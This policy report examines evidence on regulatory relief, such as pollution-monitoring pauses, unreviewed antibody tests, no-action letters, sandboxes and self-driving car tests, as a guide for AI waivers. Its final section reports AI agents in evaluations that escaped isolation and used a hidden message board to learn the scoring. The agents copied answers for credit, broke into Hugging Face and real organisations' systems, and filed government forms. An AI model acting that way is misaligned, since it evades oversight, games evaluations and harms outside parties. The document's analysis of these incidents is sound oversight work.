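On March 26, 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced a temporary policy under which it did not expect to penalise firms that missed routine monitoring, sampling, testing or reporting duties if it agreed that Covid-19 was the cause. In late June it said the policy would end on August 31, according to Brookings' *Amid COVID-19, don't ignore the links between poor air quality*. These duties involved measuring pollution rather than limiting it, but a plant that stops measuring its emissions is less likely to notice when it exceeds the limits, and officials are less likely to hear of it.

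Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, tested whether the pause affected air pollution. To find the counties where it would matter most, they used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of about 21,800 sites that release toxic chemicals. They compared counties with at least six registered sites to counties with one to five, using daily readings of fine particles from official monitors between February 24 and April 25.

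After the announcement, fine-particle pollution in the more industrial counties rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre relative to the others. The working paper gives this increase as 12% in most passages and 9% in one. The published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gives 11.8%. The readings came from government monitors, so firms that had stopped reporting could not hide an increase.

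The pandemic makes the cause hard to identify. Persico and Johnson adjusted for stay-at-home orders and used mobile phone data to track how far people travelled, but neither measure shows which factories stayed open. If industrial counties kept more of their factories and lorries running, their air would have worsened relative to other counties' even if every firm had obeyed the rules. The pollution readings also cover whole counties, so they do not show whether the extra pollution came from plants that had missed required monitoring.

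A smaller study of California, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, found signs that oil refineries kept polluting at the same level after the state shut down, possibly because of the pause. It found too little evidence to say the same of manufacturing. Andrew Wheeler, who then ran the EPA, rejected Persico and Johnson's conclusions and cited reductions in air pollution, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. A national reduction would not refute their conclusions, because they compared one group of counties with another.

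Their estimates of the health effects are much less reliable. An updated draft in 2020 linked the pause to 39% more Covid-19 cases and 19% more deaths in the industrial counties, but the estimates in the published version were 53% and 10.6%. The case data began on March 22, only four days before the announcement, so they show little of the earlier trend. The pollution estimate used a month of readings from before the announcement and barely changed between versions.

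The EPA case is the clearest example of regulatory forbearance among the four. The harm was spread over many people, as it would be with a biased screening tool. But the EPA was helping established plants through a staffing crisis, and nobody was testing a new product. The EPA also had its own monitors, whereas an AI regulator that suspended reporting duties during a trial would usually have no independent data.

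### Antibody tests sold without review

On March 16, 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let developers sell Covid-19 antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection in the blood, without an "emergency use authorization." In an emergency, the FDA normally reviews evidence on a test and issues this authorization before anyone can sell it. The tests were new, and officials did not yet know how to judge them.

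The conditions required developers to check the accuracy of their own tests, notify the FDA, and state in test reports that the agency had not reviewed the product and that the results could not diagnose a current infection. Only laboratories certified for complex work could use the tests. But developers did not have to send the FDA their data, so officials could not tell whether developers had met the most important condition, checking accuracy.

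By the end of March, 37 commercial manufacturers had told the FDA they were selling antibody tests, according to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*. A month later there were 164. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) describes established companies competing with firms that had sold scar lotions and "male enhancement powder". Some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval. The FDA also listed the unreviewed tests on its website, which West and colleagues think gave the tests undeserved legitimacy.

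The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it wrongly believed could diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, meaning that 97% of people who had never had the virus would test negative. The true figure was close to 20%. Among 950 uninfected people, a test with 97% specificity would give about 29 false positives, and one with 20% specificity would give about 760.

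Even a good test can mislead when few people have had the virus. If 50 people in 1,000 have had it, a test that detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 5% of those who have not had it will give 45 correct positives and about 48 false ones. Someone therefore has to run the test on blood samples whose status is already known, because a buyer cannot judge it by trying it on a few people and seeing whether the results look plausible.

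In April the FDA arranged for the National Cancer Institute to evaluate antibody tests. On May 4, seven weeks after relaxing the rules, the FDA set accuracy thresholds and required manufacturers to apply for authorization within ten business days of notifying it about a test. For tests already on sale, the ten days ran from the date of the new policy. Two-thirds of the applications for tests that the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022). By July 2021 the FDA had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its list. Removal does not prove that a test was bad, because a test could also be removed if its manufacturer failed to apply.

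No group of antibody tests went through normal review in the same weeks, so there is no clean comparison. The closest is with diagnostic tests, which detect a current infection. From March 16 the FDA also let manufacturers sell these before review, but required them to apply for authorization within 15 business days. Few manufacturers sold tests this way. One that did told the Office of Inspector General that insurers would not pay for its test until the FDA authorized it. Authorized tests also qualified for some protection from lawsuits, so manufacturers had two reasons to seek review even when they could have postponed it.

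Laboratories used their own version of this relief much more, and their diagnostic tests had many faults too. The FDA found design or validation problems in 82 of the first 125 applications it analysed. Having to apply later did not stop laboratories from using flawed tests in the meantime, but it gave officials the data they needed to find and correct the flaws.

These figures do not show that relief made individual developers less careful. Scarce patient samples and inexperience could also explain them. In the Office of Inspector General's survey of 237 developers of Covid-19 tests, only 28% had ever taken a product through an FDA approval or clearance process. Relief may have done most of its damage by letting in firms that review would have kept out. Critics of AI waivers expect waivers to let in risky products in the same way.

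The FDA's account changed. When the agency reversed the policy in May 2020, Shah and Shuren (2020), in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, defended the original decision as appropriate for mid-March and said the balance of risks and benefits had since shifted. In February 2021 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's medical devices centre, and his colleague Timothy Stenzel called the March policy "flawed". They wrote that if they had known what they later learned, they would not have allowed sales without review, even within the limits they had set, according to extracts in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021).

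Shuren and Stenzel also blamed demand. Oakes (2021) reports in *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* that the Trump administration had promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy and had required insurers to cover them without charge to patients. People used the tests for purposes that the science did not support, and sellers had a ready market. This explanation partly excuses the FDA, and regulators might be expected to favor more regulation. But West and colleagues at Johns Hopkins independently recommended ending the exemption, and Shuren and Stenzel accepted that, whatever else drove the flood of products, "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen".

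The virus tests are probably the closest of the four cases to a public trial of an AI product. The technology was new, developers assessed their own work, and officials expected to learn from early use, which they did. Laboratory associations told the GAO that the wider relief for Covid-19 tests had been vital in expanding capacity early in the pandemic. The main difference is the emergency, which gave the FDA a much stronger reason to accept flawed products than most AI trials would.

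### Why the results differ

| | Old planes | Malpractice caps | EPA pause | Antibody tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who else could take care? | Owners and pilots | Patients, very little | Neighbours, very little | Laboratories able to check the tests |
| Could users judge quality? | Fairly well | Poorly | The people harmed were not users | Hardly at all before independent evaluation |
| Could victims trace the harm? | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
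| How long did the relief last? | Permanent | Permanent | About five months | Seven weeks in its original form |

Accidents fell only in aviation, where pilots lost the right to sue and could do the most to prevent a crash. Taking that right from passengers made less sense, because they could do little in the air. In an AI trial, a bank with its own testing staff is like the pilot, while a loan applicant is more like a patient. Barring the bank from suing its supplier might make the bank more careful, but barring the applicant from suing would only remove a reason for the bank and its supplier to take care.

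Being able to take precautions helps people little if they cannot tell which products are dangerous. Helland and Tabarrok warn that their result may not carry over to other products, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of safety information. Shah and Shuren note that some laboratories protected themselves from bad antibody tests by checking them before use. Laredo relied on the manufacturer's figures instead. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by publishing independent test results before a trial begins. The FDA had no such results when it relaxed its rules, and Shuren and Stenzel want the government to be able to produce them before the next outbreak.

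The danger of each kind of relief depends partly on whether victims can trace the harm. Investigators examine the wreckage after a plane crash, so a limit on lawsuits removes a real deterrent. Someone with asthma can rarely prove which factory made it worse, and someone with a false antibody result may never learn it was wrong. Lawsuits deter little when harm is this hard to trace, as Shavell's model predicts, so keeping liability would not make up for waiving the rules.

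Even short-term relief did harm. The EPA study found a change in air quality within a month, and the number of antibody test makers more than quadrupled in April 2020. Companies can quickly start running a plant less carefully or importing test kits, whereas they need years to redesign a plane. AI developers can also change or release software within days, so a brief waiver could affect what they do.

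Relief can also last longer than officials intend. FDA officials told the GAO that by the autumn of 2020 they thought the risks of unauthorized Covid-19 tests had begun to outweigh the benefits, but the agency did not start to phase out the wider relief until November 2021. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that 370 unauthorized tests were still on the FDA's lists in September 2021, and that one commercial antibody test had been listed for 359 days before the agency refused to authorize it. The FDA did not know how many of the listed tests were in use. It had never specified in its policy when the relief would end, and the GAO recommended that it decide the conditions for starting and ending such relief before the next emergency.

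## What studies of no-action letters, safe harbors and sandboxes found

Those four kinds of relief went to whole groups of firms at once, but an AI developer will usually have to apply for relief, as firms do for a no-action letter or a place in a sandbox. When firms have to apply, comparing those that got relief with those that didn't can mislead, because the first group may have been riskier or safer from the start. Researchers have also tended to measure what is easy to count, such as the money firms raised or the forecasts they published, and few have measured harm to customers.

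### Upstart and its first letter

Upstart, a Californian company, makes software that decides for partner banks who gets a personal loan and at what rate. Its machine-learning model considers an applicant's education and job as well as credit history. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or age, among other things. At the time, regulators read the Act to cover "disparate impact" as well. Under that reading, a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged one group, if the practice lacked a sufficient business reason or a fairer one would serve the business as well. It was unclear how this applied to a model with hundreds of variables, some of which might be related to race.

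In September 2017 the CFPB (2017) told Upstart that its staff had "no present intention" of recommending action against the model under that Act. The letter was to last three years, but its protection was limited. It was neither a waiver nor a safe harbor, it did not bind the Bureau or any court, and staff could revoke it at any time. Staff could also still take action over past conduct if Upstart had described its product inaccurately or broken its commitments.

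In return, Upstart accepted a confidential compliance plan and reported to the Bureau every quarter. It compared its model's decisions with those of a hypothetical "traditional" model that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. It checked whether more people got credit under its own model and whether the gaps between groups were wider. If the gaps were wider, it checked whether people with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate across groups.

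Upstart (2020) reported these results when it applied for a second letter. "Near-prime" applicants are those with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660.

| Upstart's model compared with a traditional model | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional applicants approved | 27% | 44% |
| Reduction in annual interest rate (APR) | 3.57 points | 4.79 points |
| Additional near-prime applicants approved | 95% | 105% |
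| Reduction in near-prime applicants' APR | 5.42 points | 6.93 points |

The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reports some of Upstart's results. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested. Comparisons for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that called for further analysis under the plan. But Upstart ran both models itself, and the CFPB did not replicate the work.

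The figures also provide little evidence of the letter's effect. Upstart had launched its platform in 2014, three years before it received any relief, so the figures compare two models rather than Upstart with and without a letter. A better test would have compared Upstart with other companies that had similar models, before and after September 2017. A higher approval rate also does not prove that borrowers gained, because a loan that someone cannot repay leaves them worse off. Upstart named this risk in its application but reported that recent defaults were no higher than its model had predicted.

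### What an independent monitor found

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that lenders' use of educational data could penalise graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. After talks with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, it agreed in December to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor.

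Upstart had already changed the model by then. It had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and instead grouped them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment that put minority-serving colleges level with the rest on average. It presented these changes to the two organisations in August 2020, after almost three years of reporting to the Bureau. The timing suggests that outside pressure influenced this part of the model at least as much as the letter did.

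The monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no evidence that individual variables were acting as close substitutes for race or sex, but it did find significant gaps in approval rates between Black and white applicants. The Bureau's update was more favorable because it compared the new model with a traditional one, while the monitor compared approval rates between groups. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, while a new one approves 50% and 38%. The new model approves more people in both groups, and the ratio of the Black approval rate to the white one rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.76. But that ratio is still well below 0.90, the level below which the monitor looked for a fairer alternative.

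Relman Colfax measured the gaps without adjusting for applicants' creditworthiness, and they did not prove that Upstart had broken the law. It then looked for another model that could do the same job with a smaller gap. It found one that probably could, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete.

Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, then disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. If the current model scores 80 for accuracy, with a margin of error of two points, and a fairer one scores 79, the monitor would accept the fairer model because its score falls within the margin. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, which would let it reject the fairer one if the one-point gap was real. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but not this one. Relman Colfax concedes that a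 court might side with Upstart, but warns that lenders will rarely adopt fairer models if they insist on equal accuracy.

Upstart and the monitor could not resolve a question of law that the Bureau had also left unsettled, and the Bureau's 2017 letter expressly avoided interpreting the Act. A regulator can use a no-action letter to gather years of information about a product while putting off a decision on what the law requires. The monitor, Upstart and the campaigners all eventually asked regulators for guidance on how lenders should test their models.

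### Why Upstart gave up its relief

The Bureau issued a second letter in November 2020 with stricter conditions. Upstart had to test the model's effects and accuracy for different groups and research less discriminatory alternatives, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model*. Upstart also had to notify the Bureau before significantly changing the model.

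Upstart's shares began trading about two weeks later. In 2021 its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8bn through the platform. The CFPB later complained that Upstart had become a market leader after receiving the letter even though rivals had similar models, and that outsiders had taken the letter as an endorsement. This does not prove the letter caused the growth. But if investors and banks treat relief as an endorsement, firms may want it even when they don't much fear enforcement.

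On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it intended to add many new variables to its model, and the CFPB wanted time to review them. On May 27 Upstart asked to shorten the letter's term so that it would expire three days later. Banking Dive reported that a company executive said the request reflected "a need to keep our risk models accurate and up-to-date" during rapid economic change. The CFPB ended the letter on June 8, by which time Upstart had held one for most of the previous five years. In its order, the CFPB warned that the public might misread the letter and said it had not done the analysis needed to determine whether the model complied with the law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022).

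The condition worked in one respect, because Upstart could not make the change without review and also keep its protection from the Bureau. But Upstart could avoid the wait by giving up the letter, and it chose to do so after a review had held up an update for six weeks. It lost its protection but kept its product, its customers and its permission to do business, whereas a firm that needed permission to operate would have had to wait.

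Frequent updates make the problem worse. Upstart released nine major versions of its model and many minor ones between 2014 and 2020. A regulator that reviews each significant change needs enough staff to do it quickly, or the firms that update their products most often will leave the program.

In December 2020 the Bureau issued an order that protected Payactiv, which gives workers part of their wages before payday, from liability under the Truth in Lending Act. On June 3, 2022, the Bureau told Payactiv that it was considering ending the order because the company appeared to be using it in marketing to suggest an official endorsement. Payactiv asked to end the order, and the Bureau agreed.

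The Bureau's Office of Innovation granted only ten no-action letters or similar orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025). That is too few for a statistical study. Upstart was also an unusual applicant, because it was confident enough to share its data with the Bureau and later with its critics. A lender with more to hide might not have applied, so Upstart's record may make such letters look safer than they would be if more lenders had them.

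### How the Bureau's policy changed

The Bureau withdrew its policy on no-action letters in September 2022, saying the policy had not promoted innovation that benefited consumers. It issued a stricter policy in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Several of the new conditions addressed problems from the Upstart and Payactiv cases. A letter would lapse automatically if the product changed materially without approval. The Bureau would invite an applicant's competitors to apply and would not give a letter to one firm alone. Recipients could not advertise their letters, and the public would have 60 days to comment on each application.

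The policy also excluded firms that had faced enforcement over federal consumer-finance law in the past five years. This would keep out some careless applicants, but it would also complicate any later study. If firms with letters harmed fewer customers than other firms, the reason might be this screening rather than the letters.

There was little chance to find out, because in May 2025, under the Trump administration, the Bureau withdrew the new policy along with dozens of other documents (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift*, 2025). The Bureau described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" (Reg Report, *Acting CFPB head Vought rescinds 67 guidance documents issued since 2011*, 2025).

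In April 2026 the Bureau removed the disparate-impact provisions from its credit discrimination regulation for all lenders, effective July 21. Most of the roughly 64,500 commenters opposed the rule, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes, but that Act covers housing, not ordinary personal loans. The change therefore removed, for every lender, much of the legal risk that had led Upstart to seek a no-action letter. Critics of AI waivers fear that temporary relief will become permanent in this way, but Upstart's case only weakly supports this fear because the company had given up its letter four years earlier.

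### Letters from the Securities and Exchange Commission

The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have issued far more no-action letters than the CFPB. Many concern shareholder proposals for a vote at a company's annual meeting. A company that wants to leave out a proposal can ask the staff to confirm that they would not recommend action against the company.

Matsusaka, Ozbas and Yi (2021), in *Can Shareholder Proposals Hurt Shareholders?*, studied how share prices moved when the staff announced these decisions between 2007 and 2019. On average, investors reacted favourably when the staff let a company exclude a proposal. If the decision came as a surprise, the change in share price is an estimate of what investors thought the relief was worth to the company.

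This method would be a poor test of safety relief. A company's shares might rise because a waiver removed a pointless cost, or because it moved the cost of accidents on to other people. Companies also request these letters only for proposals they dislike and have some chance of excluding, so the results do not apply to shareholder proposals in general. The study shows that investors notice such letters, even though they come from staff and do not bind the courts.

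### Did protected forecasts stay accurate?

Before 1995, American companies often complained that publishing an earnings forecast put them at risk of a lawsuit if it proved wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor. It protects a company from private damages claims over a forecast if the company attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the people suing cannot prove that it knew the forecast was false. The SEC can still take enforcement action. This is the reverse of an AI waiver that suspends a regulator's penalties but leaves private lawsuits in place.

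In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) examined technology and drug companies. After the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, more of these companies published earnings and sales forecasts, and they published them more often. The increase was larger among companies that had been at greater risk of being sued. The forecasts did not become noticeably less accurate.

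The pattern supports the argument that fear of lawsuits suppresses information, and it shows no sign that companies became careless once they were protected. But investors can check a forecast against actual earnings within months, and managers who are often wrong lose credibility. A developer's assurance that its AI system is safe may go untested for years, so the same protection might do more damage in AI.

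Firms did not have to apply for this safe harbor, which removes one source of bias, but the law covered all listed companies at the same time, so there was no similar group without it to compare them with. Technology companies were growing quickly in the late 1990s and may have wanted to publish more good news even without the law. Comparing companies at high and low risk of lawsuits helps, but those at high risk were often growing fastest.

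Companies also chose how much effort to put into the warnings that earned them protection. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) found that while the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of lawsuits listed more risks, wrote about them more clearly and revised the text more from year to year. The differences narrowed after the SEC required the warnings, because companies at low risk improved theirs. This matches the earlier example in which a developer that victims rarely sued ignored the safe harbor.

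### Fines reduced for companies that report themselves

The EPA's Audit Policy, which also dates from 1995, is a closer match for the problem of developers that avoid looking for faults. A company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The EPA can still recover what the company gained by breaking the rule. For example, a factory that saved $200,000 by installing a filter late, and would normally face a further $1m penalty, may owe only the $200,000 if it reports itself. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

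Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently experienced inspections or other enforcement. They were also more likely to do so if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Stafford (2007) found that hazardous waste handlers that inspectors visited often were more likely to report violations than those that inspectors rarely visited.

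Developers have more reason to admit a breach when leniency reduces the penalty for doing so and inspections make a hidden breach likely to be found. A regulator that offered leniency but suspended its inspections would remove the second reason.

The violations that companies report may not be the ones that matter most. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared self-reported cases with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more likely to involve missing paperwork than excess pollution. Companies may have found few serious violations, or they may have found them and not reported them. It is impossible to determine which from the study's data, because they exclude violations that nobody reports or detects.

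Companies may also report small violations to gain goodwill. Stafford found that facilities that had reported their own violations were less likely to be inspected later, and that the reduction was greater for those with poor compliance records. A company could report a paperwork error to keep inspectors from finding something worse. An AI regulator that relaxed its supervision of developers after each voluntary report would give them the same incentive.

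In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that reported violations and promised to police themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had inspected these companies less, and the later record suggests that they were mostly right to trust them.

A companion study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), found limits to this. It followed industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities under heavy surveillance were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves. Those with a history of poor compliance were less likely to, as were those that made the promise after regulators explicitly threatened them with punishment.

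Self-reporting probably looks more effective than it is because companies choose whether to report. A company that has just hired a capable safety manager, for example, may report old violations and improve its compliance because of that manager. The researchers compared companies with similar records, but they could not observe everything that influenced whether a company reported. Their results are still the best evidence that conditional relief can accompany better conduct, and they come from a programme in which the underlying rules stayed in force and inspectors kept visiting.

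### Britain's financial sandbox

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016. The regulator selects firms in groups, called cohorts, and lets them test products on a limited number of customers. It can give a firm a restricted licence, individual guidance, a waiver of some rules or a no-action letter. By 2020 there were 73 such sandboxes in 57 countries, according to World Bank figures cited by the Congressional Research Service.

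*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, 2024) measured the British programme's effect on investment. After entering, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The evidence suggested that investors learned something about a firm's quality from its participation, and that participation reduced regulatory costs or uncertainty.

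The regulator chose promising applicants, so simply comparing sandbox firms with other start-ups would have exaggerated the benefit. Because firms entered at different times, the researchers could compare those already in the sandbox with those in later cohorts, which had passed the same selection process. This does not remove all of the bias, because a firm may apply just when it is ready to launch a product and was about to seek funding anyway.

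More funding could make a firm safer, because investors have more to lose from an accident, or less safe, because the firm can sign up customers faster. A firm's survival isn't a clear sign of safety either, since it can stay in business while its customers lose money. To measure harm, researchers would need to compare customers' complaints, losses and compensation at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox.

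Ahern notes that policymakers around the world have reported mixed results on whether sandboxes made markets more competitive. A sandbox directly helps only the few firms it admits, and advice services can reach many more small firms with the same resources. If investors fund sandbox firms instead of their rivals, total innovation may change little.

Selection would also distort a study of harm, perhaps by making relief look safer than it is. Critics of waivers expect the opposite, because in theory relief attracts the firms most likely to break the rules. But sandboxes tend to screen applicants carefully. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025), which favours sandboxes, compared several programmes and found that they commonly look for products that benefit the public and are ready for testing. The screening is partly meant to keep out products that would endanger people. If officials do this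 well, sandbox firms will harm fewer customers than other firms even if relief makes each of them somewhat less careful.

CIPL drew on documents and on conversations with regulators, participants and others involved in sandboxes. These people are well placed to explain what helped a project, but many have a stake in the programme's success. CIPL recommends publishing a report when each firm leaves a sandbox, which would make outside assessment easier if the reports included failures.

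The British results also cannot show how much of the benefit came from relaxing rules. Firms received guidance and supervision along with any waivers, and investors may have valued the regulator's attention more. The EU's AI sandboxes may help separate these effects, because participants get guidance and protection from fines but must still follow the rules. Ahern warns that some developers may find this unattractive and choose another route to market. If many do, that would suggest they wanted relief from the rules more than guidance.

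## How AI developers have behaved in tests

The record of actual tests partly fills the gap those studies leave, because a few tests hurt outsiders and investigators reconstructed what the developer had done beforehand. Companies have tested self-driving cars on public roads for years, and in 2026 several AI developers admitted that models under evaluation had broken into other organisations' computers. None of these companies was shielded from lawsuits.

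### Uber's fatal test in Arizona

In December 2016 Uber tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. When officials revoked the cars' registrations, Uber sent them to Arizona, which required no such permit. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in late 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Once the software determined that a crash was imminent, it waited another second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless braking. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

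When an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its managers could review video of operators at work but rarely did, and the test division had no dedicated safety manager. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the operator's inattention, but also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

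Uber had no immunity from lawsuits and settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, though the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two employees in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on, both cheap precautions that had been available before the crash.

The Uber case supports the critics' fear that light rules attract less careful developers, since the company went to Arizona after refusing to apply for a permit elsewhere. But Waymo was testing near Phoenix under the same rules without a comparable accident, so the rules alone do not explain Uber's conduct.

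### Cruise and its California permit

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had a California permit that it could lose. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The state's motor vehicle department said the video Cruise had shown it ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play all of it but had connection problems, and that they never told the officials about the dragging.

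On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5m to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. The penalties totalled about $2.1m, very little for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10bn. Losing the permits did much more damage, because it took the driverless cars off California's roads. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

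The suspension shows how much power a regulator has over a firm that needs its permission to operate, but it is less clear that this power made Cruise candid. A company that expects to lose its permit over an accident has a strong reason to play the accident down, so the regulator needs a separate, heavier penalty for concealment.

Federal policy has since moved towards easier exemptions. NHTSA can excuse a manufacturer from particular vehicle safety standards if the car is as safe overall as one that meets them. This allows the sale of a car without a steering wheel, for example. Such an exemption usually lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2025 NHTSA promised to decide applications within months instead of years, and extended a separate exemption for research and demonstrations from imported vehicles to American-built ones. It also relaxed its crash-reporting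 order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. People injured by an exempt vehicle can still sue. The cap on vehicles limits how many people a mistaken exemption can endanger, but neither the SANDBOX Act nor the CLARITY Act's AI labs would set such a limit.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Internal tests can endanger outsiders, though they should be safer for them than trials on public roads. In July 2026, OpenAI was running routine internal tests of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them in what it considered an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The models escaped that environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

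According to the safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI began the experiments on July 8 and launched tens of thousands of agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks on their own. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a Redwood Research contractor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

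Drawing on OpenAI's technical account, Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the board, but the employees on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' interference with the tool that hosted the board caused an outage, and the larger experiments began days later.

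OpenAI also reported that the protections it uses on released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but that it was not using them in these tests. Its training had probably made matters worse, because some models had earned rewards for completing tasks in ways OpenAI never intended. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit.

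Legal penalties could influence decisions like the one on June 27. Suppose that stopping an evaluation costs a developer $2m in lost research time, and that letting it run carries a 5% chance of a break-in. The developer saves money by continuing unless it expects to lose more than $40m from a break-in. If a break-in would do $100m of harm to others but the developer expects to lose only $10m, it will continue, even though stopping would prevent $5m of expected harm. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way. The staff on call may have misread the alert, in which case a larger penalty would have helped only if it had led managers to set stricter rules in advance.

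OpenAI had acknowledged its models' role by July 21. It gave the outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, although METR (2026) notes that the data for its second report still had gaps, which OpenAI filled with a broader set in mid-August. OpenAI also paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of one, Astra. It promised tighter network controls, regular security tests, closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central team for incidents. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first treated the attack as a security failure and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

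### Break-ins and false filings by other models

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four similar incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

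Nobody had made sure that the test was disconnected before the models started, a more basic precaution than the one missing at OpenAI. Telling a model that its surroundings are simulated is not a safeguard, and may make an accident worse if the statement is false.

In another Anthropic test, unrelated to hacking, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

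Developers often took weeks or months to tell anyone about such incidents. The table draws on Hoefer and on Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.

| Incident | Delay | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | A month from discovery to telling the government | An email to a general public inbox |
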